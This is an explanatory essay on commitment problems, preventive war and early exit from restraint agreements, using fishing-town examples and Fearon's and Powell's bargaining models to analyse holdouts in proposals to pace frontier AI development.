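# Commitment problems and early exit from agreements when a rival's power is rising fast

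## What a commitment problem is and why outsiders strain an agreement

A commitment problem arises when a deal that all sides prefer fails because someone will later have reason to break it and nothing can stop them. Political scientists use the idea mainly to explain wars, but it is also relevant to agreements to hold back from an activity, such as fishing or training ever more powerful AI systems, because these agreements rarely include everyone capable of that activity.

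For example, two fishing towns might agree to keep to ten boats each so that the fish stock in their bay can recover. A third town also has ten boats but does not sign. It fishes as hard as it can, and the profits pay for three more boats next year and four more the year after. The first two towns are restrained parties, a term that covers any state, company or other body that limits its own activity under an agreement or pledge. The third town is a holdout, an actor outside the agreement that keeps doing what the restrained parties have limited. Its extra catch is only an irritation at first, but after some years its fleet is big enough to crowd the other towns off the best grounds, and they have to take whatever share it leaves them.

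Theorists call this a power shift, a change over time in what each side could secure by fighting or acting alone. The holdout is the rising side because people expect its relative power to grow. The two towns are the declining side because people expect their relative power to shrink, even though neither has lost a boat.

Suppose the mayor of one restrained town sees this coming. She could keep to the cap and hope that the holdout stays modest, or drop the cap now and start building while the gap is three boats rather than thirty. The choice is harder if the shipwright has moved away and the crews have found other work, because a town that lifts its cap this spring then gets no new boats until next spring. That delay is the restart lag, the time a restrained party needs to return to full speed after it stops holding back. The longer the lag, the earlier she has to drop the cap to stay level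 with the holdout.

If all three towns race, the stock collapses and everyone loses, including the holdout, so a deal would be sensible. The holdout could promise, for instance, to leave its neighbors a fair share of the grounds however large its fleet becomes. But the mayor has no reason to rely on that promise.

### Why the stronger side's promise is worth so little

The holdout may be sincere. Slantchev's university lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), explain that a rising side can want to bind itself, since a believable promise would spare it a fight while it is still weak. It cannot, because its later conduct will depend on the incentives it has then, and once it is stronger, keeping to the old terms means handing over things it could keep. Both sides can foresee this. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a short post on the conflict research blog Political Violence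 at a Glance, describes the result. The rising state would like to give a guarantee and the declining state would like to accept it, but both know that it will be worthless once the rising state dominates.

Inside a country, courts enforce agreements. A small firm can sign a ten-year contract with a firm that will soon be much larger, because a judge will hold the larger firm to it. States have no such judge. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy. Slantchev points out that the term refers to the lack of a world government that could make states keep their promises when it no longer suits them, not to chaos.

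Two sides that expect to deal with each other for years can often keep promises without a court, because either can answer a breach by withdrawing its own cooperation, and that loss may outweigh whatever the cheat would gain. According to Slantchev, this threat is much weaker when one side can hope to settle the matter permanently by force. The matching worry in AI is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can get its way against all rivals and keep doing so. A company or state with such a lead would have little reason to care whether the others cooperate in the future. Even a mistaken belief that AI could give someone such a lead is enough to weaken the usual grounds for trusting a long-term partner.

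### Fearon's puzzle

The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, started from the fact that every side in a war suffers losses. Whatever the outcome, both sides would have done better to agree to it beforehand and keep what the fighting destroyed. So some deal should always be better for both than war. Yet deals fail, and mistrust alone does not explain why people fight.

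In his example, two people have to split $100. Either can force a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, and neither will accept less. That leaves $40 to divide, and any whole-dollar split from 31–69 to 69–31 makes both better off than fighting. This $40 is the bargaining surplus, the amount left after each side has received as much as it could expect from fighting. It equals the combined cost of the fight, so the more destructive a war would be, the harder it is to explain why anyone starts one.

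Fearon found that most of the standard explanations for war do not explain why states fight when a deal would be less expensive. Nothing stops states from attacking each other, but that does not explain why they would choose to. A state may expect to gain more than it loses by fighting, but a deal could bring the same gain at less expense. The claim that a declining state attacks because its rival is growing does not explain why the rival, which is still weak and has every reason to avoid a war, does not offer concessions, now and later, that would make the attack pointless.

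Fearon thought two answers held up well. The first is that each side may know things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and may have reason to bluff about them, so each may misjudge what the other will accept. The second is the commitment problem, in which both sides see the situation clearly but still cannot rely on a deal. Fearon allowed a third possibility, that some prizes cannot be divided, but found it less convincing. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that disputes over indivisible things are commitment problems too, because an agreement that both sides prefer to fighting still exists, but they cannot count on each other to keep it.

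More information helps when the problem is bluffing, but it may do nothing for a commitment problem and can even make things worse. Powell describes conflicts in which a state fights because it has finally learned enough about its adversary to decide that it would rather fight than meet the adversary's demands.

In Fearon's version, the lack of trust comes from the situation and requires no bad motives. The declining side "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown, even if it doesn't expect an attack. Levy, in *Preventive War*, gives a longer list of what declining states worry about: weaker bargaining leverage, escalating demands, and the risk of a later war under worse conditions. The first two are enough to worry the mayor, even if the third town never rams a boat.

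A power shift breaks a deal only when the coming loss of power is large and fast compared with the losses from fighting. Powell also warns that "commitment problem" becomes a catch-all label that explains nothing if all a set of conflicts has in common is that nobody could make binding promises. He suggests that the common mechanism is a large, rapid shift in power.

### Attacking first and leaving first

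A state attacks preventively to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and preemptively because it expects the rival to strike very soon. Journalists often swap the two words, but the reasoning differs. According to Levy, a state that preempts does not want a war but thinks it has no choice, while a state that attacks preventively wants the war now because it expects worse if it waits.

Fearon illustrates preemption with two gunslingers in a place with no effective sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather both live in peace than face an open gunfight. Yet neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. The prospect of meeting again tomorrow does not help, because the one who trusts wrongly may be killed first. Fearon judged preventive motives to be more common and more important in practice than preemptive ones. Powell finds the same mechanism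 behind both, since a large advantage from striking first is itself a sudden shift in power.

In an early exit, a restrained party leaves an agreement or drops a pledge before a holdout has overtaken it, without attacking anyone. The mayor does this if she orders new boats while the third town is only three ahead. Preemptive defection is the general term for all three kinds of behavior. It means acting against a rival, or abandoning restraint, before an expected power shift has happened, and it depends on both timing and motive. A town that lifts its cap after the holdout has passed it is reacting to a shift that has already happened. If a town lifts its cap because the fishermen voted out the mayor, the holdout may have had nothing to do with the decision, whatever reason the new mayor gives in public.

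It is unclear how far a theory of war can explain early exit. A successful preventive attack reduces the rival's growing strength, while early exit leaves the holdout as strong as it was and only frees the leaver to grow as well. Early exit looks more like the other options Levy lists for a declining state, such as building up its own arms or reviving its economy. He adds that a fast shift in power leaves less time for any of these, which makes a military response more likely. A restrained party with a long restart lag is similarly short of time.

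### Three different fears

People who say that an agreement cannot survive competition may have any of three worries in mind, and the remedies differ.

A town outside the agreement may pull ahead of the towns that restrain themselves. The third town made no promise to limit its boats, so it can add more without breaking one. Everyone in the bay can already count its boats, so inspectors would tell the restrained towns nothing new. It could help to bring the third town into the agreement, slow it down, or make its lead matter less.

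A fellow member may cheat in secret, as when one of the two restrained towns hides an eleventh boat in a cove. Inspection is the obvious remedy. Without it, an honest town may quit simply because it cannot tell whether its partner is honest.

A member that is rising may later demand new terms. Suppose one of the two towns keeps strictly to ten boats but grows rich from a new harbor, and in five years it tells its partner that equal shares no longer make sense. No outsider is involved, and inspection would not help because neither town has cheated. This is the closest of the three to Fearon's own model, in which one party to a bargain grows stronger and cannot commit to ignoring its new strength. Fearon suggests that the rising side may want to limit or hand over some of the sources of that strength, since doing so could prevent an attack on it.

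An outsider fits the theory less neatly, because a holdout that has promised nothing has no promise to break. The commitment problem is that the holdout cannot bind itself not to exploit its lead later, which prevents a deal that would keep the restrained parties in the agreement. If the holdout gains more from racing than anyone could offer it, the agreement may still collapse, but the cause is then that the two sides want incompatible things, not that the holdout cannot commit. Fear of the holdout and fear of a partner's cheating can also reinforce each other. A town that is worried about the holdout has more reason to hide a boat, and its partner has more reason to suspect that it has done so.

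### Who could be a holdout in AI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing, which means deliberately developing the most capable AI systems (frontier AI) at less than maximum speed. Companies could keep training models under the proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), but he wants them to take enough time to make each model safe and have outside evaluators confirm it. His plan has three steps. First, each company gives evaluators access like that of an employee, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

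Who the holdouts are depends on who slows down. If one company slowed down alone, every competitor would be a holdout. If all the leading companies in democracies slowed down, the holdouts would be developers elsewhere, perhaps backed by a state. If the governments signed as well, participants would worry less about outsiders and more about secret cheating, which is why Amodei stresses how hard it would be to verify compliance.

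Most of this debate concerns China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that the September essay also urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and that China's commerce ministry attacked the essay. Export controls slow the side that might overtake, but they may also make that side less willing to join an agreement, though one ministry's reply to one essay is thin evidence of what Beijing would accept in a negotiation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," which is a direct statement of the fear of outsiders. Amodei's company would also lose money by stopping, so the statement is better evidence that AI leaders voice this fear than that the fear decides what they do.

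A holdout can also be a company. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The one-page text provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight and refers vaguely to future laws. It covers how to develop AI, not how fast, so signing it does not amount to pacing. Still, it is an example of a promise with no enforcer, and a company that did not sign lacks even the moral obligation. Congress could turn such a pledge into law for American companies, but no authority above Washington and Beijing could do the same for an agreement between them.

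The third kind of holdout is a developer that publishes its models for anyone to download. A small developer well behind the leaders can still strain an agreement this way, because nobody can recall the files once they are out, even if the developer later joins. Since everyone can copy the models, publishing them erodes the restrained parties' lead over everybody at once, rather than giving a single rival a lead.

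Fast-growing AI advantages among those outside an agreement might push restrained parties to leave early rather than wait, as the example of the fishing towns suggests. But Levy notes that states do not always attack when they see a rival rising, and a restrained party that sees a holdout gaining on it can also decide to stay in the agreement.

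## The bargaining model: how a large, fast power shift defeats a deal

States often leave a rising rival alone, so a theory of commitment problems has to explain why some power shifts lead to war and others don't. Fearon and Powell use models to compare how much power shifts, how quickly, and how much a war would destroy. Both assume that the two sides know each other's strength and aims perfectly, which rules out bluffing and misjudgment.

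### A new pie every year

Fearon's two people with $100 bargained only once. A power shift takes time, so the model needs more than one round, and the mathematics is simplest if the rounds go on forever. Suppose two states share a territory that yields one pie a year, worth 1. They divide each pie when it arrives and cannot commit in advance to how they will divide later ones.

A pie next year is worth a little less to the two sides than a pie today. Economists express this with a discount factor, δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1. The closer δ is to 1, the more patient the sides are. At δ = 0.95, next year's pie is worth 0.95 of a pie today, the following year's is worth about 0.90, and all the pies, including today's, are worth 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20. Powell writes B for this total.

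Either side can start a war instead of dividing the pie. The war happens once and the winner keeps the territory for good, but the fighting destroys a fraction d of every pie from then on. If the rising side wins with probability p, war is worth an average of p(1 − d)B to the rising side and (1 − p)(1 − d)B to the declining side.

If p = 0.3 and d = 0.2, war is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 20 = 4.8 to the rising side and 0.7 × 0.8 × 20 = 11.2 to the declining side. That adds up to 16 out of 20, and the 4 that war would destroy is the bargaining surplus. Any permanent split that gives the rising side between 24 and 44 percent of each pie makes both sides better off than fighting.

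Suppose the rising side's chance of winning will go up by Δ next year and stay there. If Δ = 0.3, its chance doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. From then on it could get the equivalent of 48 percent of every pie by fighting, so it will not settle for less. But the declining side would rather fight today than give up more than 44 percent for good, so no fixed split is acceptable to both sides before and after the shift.

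### The most that the rising side can offer

To avoid a war, the rising side can give up at most the whole of this year's pie, because next year's pie does not exist yet.

It can also promise a share of the later pies, but only up to a point. Let M₁(t+1) stand for what the rising side could secure by fighting next year. If it promised to keep less than this, nobody would believe it, because next year it could do better by going to war. The most it can credibly leave to the declining side from next year on is therefore B − M₁(t+1), and the declining side discounts this by δ because it has to wait a year. Its best possible payoff from staying at peace is

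1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)].

Let M₂(t) stand for what the declining side could secure by fighting now. If M₂(t) is larger than this best payoff, no offer can keep the peace. The value of all the pies equals this year's pie plus the discounted value of the rest, so B = 1 + δB, and the best payoff shortens to B − δM₁(t+1). Moving terms across and subtracting M₁(t) from both sides gives the inequality that Powell calls the inefficiency condition:

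δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side measures how much the rising side's payoff from fighting grows in one round, and the right side is the bargaining surplus. The deal fails when the power shift in a single round is larger than that surplus.

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, proved this for a broad class of bargaining games, including ones in which power shifts at random and the two sides know only the odds. If the condition holds at some point along every path that avoids fighting, then every equilibrium involves some waste. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The proof matters because many other games have both a wasteful equilibrium and a better one, which makes it hard to explain why sensible players would end up in the worse one.

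With the payoffs from war filled in, very patient players (δ close to 1) fight when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

Dividing by 1 − d gives a threshold for the shift itself. If a war destroys 10 percent of the pie, the rising side's chance of winning has to jump by more than 11 percentage points to rule out every deal. If it destroys 20 percent, the threshold is 25 points. If it destroys half, the threshold is 100 points, which no shift can exceed. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) adds trade barriers to the standard model, and the two sides still avoid war only if it would do the declining side enough damage.

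### The numbers

The table applies the exact condition, which does not assume extreme patience, to a war that destroys 20 percent of the pie, where the rising side starts with a 30 percent chance of winning.

| Discount factor (δ) | Power shift (Δ) | Declining side's payoff from fighting now | Its best payoff from waiting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 11.2 | 10.88 | War |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 11.2 | 12.4 | A deal can hold |
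| 0.90 | 0.3 | 5.6 | 5.68 | A deal can hold |

In the top row, the rising side could secure 0.6 × 0.8 × 20 = 9.6 by fighting next year. That leaves 10.4 for the declining side, which is worth 9.88 today, and this year's pie brings the total to 10.88. This best offer is 0.32 too low to prevent a war that destroys 4, a shortfall of about a third of one pie.

If the shift were 20 points instead of 30, the rising side could secure only 8 next year. The declining side could then get as much as 1 + 0.95 × 12 = 12.4 by waiting, so it would have no need to fight.

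The bottom row has the larger shift again, but the two sides are less patient. All the pies together are now worth 10 instead of 20, so this year's whole pie is a much larger part of what is at stake, and it is just enough to make up for the worse terms later. Peace gives way to war when the discount factor rises above about 0.917. Patience usually helps long-term partners cooperate, but it makes a deal harder here because the more the declining side cares about a future in which it will be weak, the less one good year can compensate it.

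The discount factor also depends on how long a round lasts. Speed matters because the rising side can hand over only the pie available before the shift is complete, which is a month's worth if the shift takes a month rather than a year. If the same 30-point rise took two years in equal steps, the declining side could receive two whole pies first, which would raise its best payoff from waiting to about 11.34 and keep the peace.

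### Who sets the terms after the shift

The declining side can get at most 12.4 from waiting. It gets that much only if the rising side, once strong, keeps no more than it could have won by fighting and leaves the entire surplus to the declining side. This is possible in Powell's version of the war model because the declining side makes the offers.

Fearon's version gives that power to the rising side, which announces a division each year that the declining side can accept or fight over. Once it is strong, the rising side demands as much as it can without provoking a war. In the example with a 20-point shift, everything the declining side gets from next year on would then be worth only 8, the same as fighting then. Waiting would be worth 1 + 0.95 × 8 = 8.6, far less than the 11.2 it can get by attacking now. Even a shift of about 3 points would be enough to cause a war.

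Fearon treats the damage from war as a single loss, c, rather than a fraction of every pie. If the rising side's chance of winning goes from p₁ to p₂, the declining side attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

At δ = 0.95, the right side of the condition is only 0.01 even if war costs the declining side four whole pies, so a rise in the rival's power from 30 to 33 percent is enough to defeat a deal.

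Powell's condition is therefore sufficient for war but not necessary. No arrangement can save the deal if the shift is larger than the bargaining surplus, but if it is smaller, a deal is possible, and whether the two sides reach one depends on who gets the surplus. In a later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell concedes that the condition seems to need a very large shift and that this "may seem substantively suspect." The objection is weaker if the rising side will be able to dictate terms, since a much smaller shift can then be enough to defeat a deal. In practice, it is hard to know in advance who will set the terms, and therefore how large the shift would have to be.

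Fearon points out that the declining side has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept larger demands, the rising side would have no reason to raise its demands, and the declining side would not need to attack this year. But after the shift, fighting is worth less to the declining side, so it would give in, and its rival knows this.

### Striking first as a power shift

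The same kind of arithmetic shows how a large first-strike advantage acts as a power shift.

Suppose a state wins with probability p + f if it attacks and p − f if the other side attacks it. The difference, 2f, measures how much it gains by striking first. For two equally matched states with f = 0.15, the attacker wins 65 percent of the time. If war destroys 20 percent of the pie, each state can expect 0.65 × 0.8, or 52 percent of the original pie, from attacking first. Each therefore needs at least 52 percent to leave the other alone, and the pie cannot be divided that way. With f = 0.1 each needs 48 percent, so a peaceful split exists, but it has only 4 points of room. Without any advantage from striking first it would have 20. In general, no split is safe from attack when

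2f(1 − d) > d.

This condition has the same form as the one for very patient players facing a rising rival, with 2f in place of Δ. Powell explains that a state that chooses to bargain gives up its chance to strike first and hands that chance to its opponent, so its own probability of winning immediately falls from p + f to p − f.

Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 apparently believed that striking first brought a great advantage, yet they had lived at peace with the same military technology before then. He thought it more plausible that first-strike advantages worsen other problems by leaving fewer deals that both sides can trust. If only a 4-point range of splits is safe, a small misjudgment of what the other side will accept can lead to war.

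He also warned that people use "offensive advantage" to mean different things. If it means only that attacking takes fewer resources than defending, the range of workable deals narrows, but no commitment problem arises. If it means that weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely, war may become less attractive, because leaders who care most about survival will not want to risk total defeat.

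### Concessions that make the other side stronger

States often bargain over things that also help them fight, such as land, so a state that concedes them may make its rival more dangerous. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for defending Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns refused largely because they feared Stalin might use the islands to press them for more, and the Winter War followed.

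Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found that a state usually need not fight over the first concession of this kind, even if more demands will follow. In his model, one state proposes a new division of territory each year, and the other accepts it or goes to war. The odds in that war depend on how much land each side held the year before. No war happens as long as a little more land changes the odds only a little. Each year, the state making the demands asks for as much as the other will give up without fighting, a practice known as salami tactics.

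If a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, the size of each slice is c(1 − δ)², where c is the cost of war to the state giving way. At δ = 0.95 and c = 4, that is 1 percent of the territory a year. A state that starts with half the land loses all of it in about fifty years without any fighting. If land had no effect on military power, the same state would give up 20 percent at once and nothing afterward. Knowing that each concession will lead to another makes the state yield more slowly, but it still does not survive, so a peace without a commitment problem can be very bad for the weaker side.

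Salami tactics do not always go this far. In Fearon's model, if extra land improves the odds of winning a war only slightly when the two states are roughly equal, they reach a stable and fairly even division from almost any starting point. If extra land improves the odds a lot, the smaller state gradually disappears.

War becomes possible when power jumps instead of changing gradually. In one of Fearon's examples, two states have their capitals at opposite ends of a territory, and a river halfway between them is the border. An army that gains even a foothold across the river is certain to win, because the river no longer protects the defender. Suppose one state becomes better at turning its resources into military power, and would now probably win a war fought from the current border. It may then prefer war to keeping only half of the land. Its neighbor would give up a little land to avoid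 war, but any land it gave up would be a foothold across the river. Both would benefit if the stronger state could commit to taking no more, but nothing would hold it to that promise.

The same can happen if the disputed thing, such as a fort or an island, cannot be divided into small pieces, because each concession then shifts power by a fixed amount. Even then, war occurs only if one side prefers fighting to the present division. In Fearon's model with equally efficient states, this happens when power is moderately unequal. The division is stable when power is roughly equal or extremely unequal.

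Fearon's calculations imply that a jump of any size can cause a war if the states are patient enough. Powell showed that this result depends partly on how the model counts the losses from fighting. If war causes a single fixed loss, that loss becomes negligible when patient states compare it with an endless series of pies. If war instead destroys a fraction d of every pie, and the side making the concessions also sets their terms, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d). When d = 0.2, this threshold is 25 points, the same as for preventive war. If the dissatisfied side sets the terms, a jump of any size can still cause war.

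### What the result depends on

The result depends first on the lack of anyone to enforce an agreement. In the example that ends in war, if an outside power could hold both sides to a permanent split of 34 percent for the rising side and 66 percent for the declining side, the rising side would get 6.8 instead of 4.8 and the declining side 13.2 instead of 11.2. Without such a power, the rising side could demand at least 48 percent from next year on.

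Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, argues that states can often do without an enforcer, because they can bargain over the power shift itself. A rising state can scrap a weapons program or pull its troops back from a border, and its later weakness then keeps it to the deal. He proves that war never happens in a two-round model with this option, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been. In the example, the rising side would only have to limit its gain to 27 points instead of 30 to make a deal possible.

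This is a serious objection to treating a power shift as a sufficient cause of war, but it leaves part of the commitment problem unsolved, because the rising state has to be able to give up strength in a way that it cannot quickly reverse. Chadefaux's basic model also assumes that the sources of military power have no other value, which is reasonable for cannons but not for factories or scientific knowledge. He shows that such bargains can fail if third parties or domestic politics make them too damaging to accept, or if one side cares more about the future than the other. He cites the French prime minister's order of July 30, 1914, to withdraw troops ten kilometers from the German border as an example of a state limiting its ability to attack, though the two countries were at war within days.

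The result also requires a limit on what the rising side can transfer right away. If it could hand over 1.32 pies this year instead of 1, the declining side would have no reason to attack. Powell notes that foreign aid or access to capital markets could help by raising this limit. But a loan would work only if the lender expected the rising side to repay it after becoming strong, so borrowing also depends on a credible promise.

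The limit is tighter in bad years, when there is less to share. Powell illustrates this with Acemoglu and Robinson's model of coups. A government elected by the poor majority wants to stop a rich elite from seizing power during a recession. It can cut taxes on the rich to zero this year but no lower, so it also has to promise low taxes in later years. The elite knows that once the economy recovers, it will no longer be able to threaten a coup and the government will raise taxes again, so it seizes power during the recession.

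Finally, fighting has to lock in a gain. The declining side attacks because victory would protect it from the bad terms it expects later. An actor can also lock in a gain without violence, as in de Figueiredo's model of party politics, which Powell reviews. A party that rarely wins elections may use a spell in office to surround its policies with cumbersome procedures that make them hard for the next government to overturn. The policies work less well as a result, but the party accepts this because its opponents would otherwise soon repeal them. Powell's condition covers such cases because M₁ and M₂ can stand for anything an actor can secure on its own.

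A state may also fight to save the cost of deterring its enemy. The basic model assumes that armies cost nothing, but years of deterrence can be very expensive. Powell shows that if the two sides together spend a larger share of their resources on deterrence than a war would destroy, at least one of them may prefer to fight even if power is not shifting. President Eisenhower raised this possibility in 1953, when he wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell treats this as a separate mechanism, so a state that attacks a growing rival may be doing so because of the cost of its own defenses.

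In the simple war model, the winner eliminates the loser, which ends the commitment problem. Leventoğlu and Slantchev object in *The Armed Peace* (2006) that real wars seldom end this way. By their count, 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended before either side won a total military victory. If the loser survives and can grow strong again, it is unclear what the war has solved, and why the two sides could not have made the same peace without fighting.

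Their own answer is a model in which war is a series of battles, with a chance to negotiate before each one. Each side wants to end the fighting as soon as it can, so neither can credibly threaten a long war in response to a surprise attack. An attacker therefore expects to lose less from a surprise attack, which makes peace harder to maintain. As the fighting uses up what they are competing for, each side has less to gain from another attack, and a settlement can eventually hold. In this model, a large, rapid power shift is necessary for war but not sufficient. Their objection is even more relevant to leaving an agreement, because a party that leaves may not lock in anything.

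## Extensions of the model: slow, uncertain and deliberate power shifts

In the basic model, power shifts once and suddenly, and both sides foresee the shift but have no control over whether it happens. Real rivals may gain a little every year for decades, secretly develop a weapon that may never work, or agree to stop growing in return for concessions. Some of these differences make a deal harder to keep than in the basic model, and others make it easier.

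### Slow shifts that keep going

In the earlier example, the deal fails if the rival's chance of winning rises 30 points in one year, but a deal can survive if the same rise takes two. Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, found that slow shifts can also cause war if they persist. His model lets power shift over any number of rounds, and he derives a condition for war that covers more cases than Powell's.

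Small steps add up because the declining side looks further ahead than next year. Suppose war still destroys 20 percent of the pie and the discount factor is still 0.95, but the rising side's chance of winning grows by 10 points a year, from 30 percent to 70 percent over four years. Each step is well below the roughly 28-point jump in one year that would rule out a deal. But after four years the rising side could secure 0.7 × 0.8 × 20 = 11.2 by fighting, and nobody would believe its promise to accept less. That 11.2 is worth about 9.12 today. Even if the declining side received every pie until then, it could get at most 20 − 9.12 = 10.88 by staying at peace, which is less than the 11.2 it can get by fighting now.

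In the notation of the basic model, peace cannot last if, for some number of years k,

δᵏM₁(t+k) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

With k = 1, this is Powell's condition. A larger k gives the rising side more time to grow, but it also puts the growth further off, and the declining side cares less about distant losses. Slow growth therefore makes a deal fail only if it outpaces the discounting.

| Yearly rise in the rising side's chance of winning | How far ahead the declining side has to look before peace is worse than fighting now |
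|---|---|
| 30 points | 1 year, when the chance reaches 60 percent |
| 10 points | 4 years, when it reaches 70 percent |
| 7 points | 7 years, when it reaches 79 percent |
| 5 points | No horizon is long enough, although the rising side ends up certain to win |

Krainin also found that a shift may cause war only after a delay. Suppose everyone knows that the rising side's odds of winning a war will stay the same for ten years and then jump by 30 points. The 9.6 pies that the rising side could secure after the jump are worth about 5.5 today, and both sides gain by sharing ten more whole pies before a war destroys anything, so the declining side waits and attacks just before the jump. A long peace is therefore weak evidence that two rivals have no commitment problem.

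These results connect the bargaining model with the older power transition theory, which attributes great wars to differences in growth over decades. They also imply that a holdout that gains modestly every year can damage an agreement as much as one that makes a sudden breakthrough, but only if the restrained parties expect the gains to continue. At 10 points a year, a deal can survive if the growth stops after three years but not if it continues for a fourth. In Krainin's model both sides know the whole future path of power, while a real government that has watched a rival grow for three years has to guess about the next one.

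### Shifts that someone chooses

Economic growth rarely shifts power as fast as the basic model requires. Monteiro argues in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which a government can decide not to make. The post summarizes a model that Monteiro developed with Alexandre Debs, in which the result depends on whether other states can see the investment.

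If states can observe a rival's weapons program perfectly, peace always prevails. A state knows that starting a program large enough to shift power would provoke a preventive attack before the program was finished, so the threat deters it from starting. War therefore requires some uncertainty about what the other side is doing.

The post on Political Violence at a Glance gives examples of the difference between economic growth and a decision to arm. Japan and West Germany grew quickly relative to the United States in the 1980s, but neither built a powerful military or nuclear weapons, and Washington never regarded them as security threats. Iran was not catching up economically, but building a nuclear weapon would have transformed its position by protecting it from an American invasion.

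A small game with invented numbers shows how much detection matters. A state can start a secret weapons program, which lowers its payoff by 2. If the program succeeds, the state gains 8 and its rival loses 8. The rival can stop the program by attacking, in which case the rival loses 4 and the state loses 8. If there is a program, the rival's spies find proof with probability s, and they never find false proof.

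A rival with proof attacks, because losing 4 is better than losing 8. If it attacks only when it has proof, the state can expect to gain

8(1 − s) − 8s − 2

from starting a program. This is negative once s is above 0.375, so the state stays out of the weapons business and nobody fights. Detection does not have to be perfect. Spies who would catch a program two times in five are good enough here.

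At s = 0.25, they are not. If the rival always waited for proof, the state would always start a program. But a rival that expected a program every time would attack without proof, and then the state would have no reason to pay for one. The only equilibrium is for both sides to be unpredictable. The state starts a program four times in seven, and a rival without proof attacks half the time. On average, 14 such confrontations would end like this:

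| Outcome | Number out of 14 |
|---|---|
| The rival finds proof and attacks | 2 |
| The rival has no proof but attacks, and there is a program | 3 |
| The rival has no proof but attacks, and there is no program | 3 |
| The rival holds back and a hidden program succeeds | 3 |
| The rival holds back and there is no program | 3 |

Three of the eight attacks are mistakes, although the rival reasons correctly from what it knows. When its spies report nothing, there is still an even chance that they have missed something. The game resembles the 2003 Iraq war in this respect.

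If an attack cost the rival 2 instead of 4, the rival would need less suspicion to act, and a larger share of its attacks would be mistakes. The state would start a program only 4 times in 13, but the rival would attack a state without a program in about 35 percent of all confrontations, up from about 21 percent. A state without a program therefore has a strong interest in proving that it has none, but may be unable to.

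Inspection is more useful here than in the example of the fishing towns, where everyone could already count the boats. It can prevent a shift, but only if the other side can make an effective threat. A town that can respond to new boats only by building its own may not deter its neighbor. AI development falls somewhere between growth and deliberate choice. Companies choose how much to invest largely for commercial reasons, so they might keep building more capable systems even if nobody wanted a strategic advantage.

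### Borrowing to compensate the declining side

In the basic model, the rising state can hand over no more than this year's pie, even if it will be very rich later. *War with Sovereign Debt*, by Krainin, Ramsay and Wang, compares such a state to a business that is solvent but short of cash. In the paper's example, war costs each side half of one year's pie, and the rising state will have an even chance of winning after the shift. By fighting then, it could secure the equivalent of about nine pies today. If it could borrow against all of that, it could offer its rival many times more than the basic model allows.

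Krainin and his coauthors make the loan credible by assuming that the rising state repays whenever it can, because a default would shut it out of credit markets when it next needed them. They admit that this is a stark simplification. The lender in their model is a bond market outside the conflict, because a declining state that lent to its rival would have no more reason to expect repayment than to expect any other concession. They prove that loans among states that might one day fight each other cannot rule out preventive war.

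Even with an outside lender, borrowing fails if the interest is so high that the rising state would rather fight than pay it, or if the lender refuses because the state is too unlikely to be able to repay.

The most surprising result is that the risk of default makes unlikely but extreme power shifts more dangerous than likely but moderate ones of the same average size. A simplified example shows why. A rising state has to borrow 4.8 pies to satisfy its rival, and the lender wants 25 percent interest over the life of the loan, so it must get back 6 pies on average. Without a power shift, the state could repay at most 2.

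If a shift is certain to add 5 pies to what the state can repay, the state can repay up to 7. It promises 6, and the loan goes ahead. Now suppose that the shift has only a one-in-three chance of happening but would add 15 pies. The average gain is still 5, so the rival wants the same compensation. But the lender gets repaid only if the shift happens, so the state has to promise 18 pies in that case. It could repay only 17, so there is no loan and the rival attacks.

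Krainin and his coauthors suggest that this could make a nuclear weapons program more dangerous than buying conventional weapons. A program may have little chance of succeeding in any given year but would change the balance of power a great deal if it did. A small chance that a rival gains a decisive strategic advantage from AI would pose the same kind of risk. A restrained party could demand compensation for that risk today, while the holdout might have nothing to offer unless its effort succeeded.

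The model also implies that war becomes more likely when interest rates rise, since loans that could have kept the peace become too expensive. A war in one region could therefore spread by raising the price of credit for states elsewhere. Krainin and his coauthors give the example of American lending to Europe, which fell from $598 million in 1928 to $142 million in 1929. This hurt Germany especially because it relied on American loans to pay reparations. They leave open how much this contributed to the Second World War.

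The journal version, *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022), adds data on pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992, building on an earlier study by Lemke. The data support the effect of interest rates but do not test the claim about unlikely but extreme shifts, which rests only on the model. The role of borrowing is also hard to observe directly, because a government that borrows for roads may free up other money for concessions to a rival. According to the working paper, any rising power with both debt and peace, such as China, is evidence for the theory, though not very convincing.

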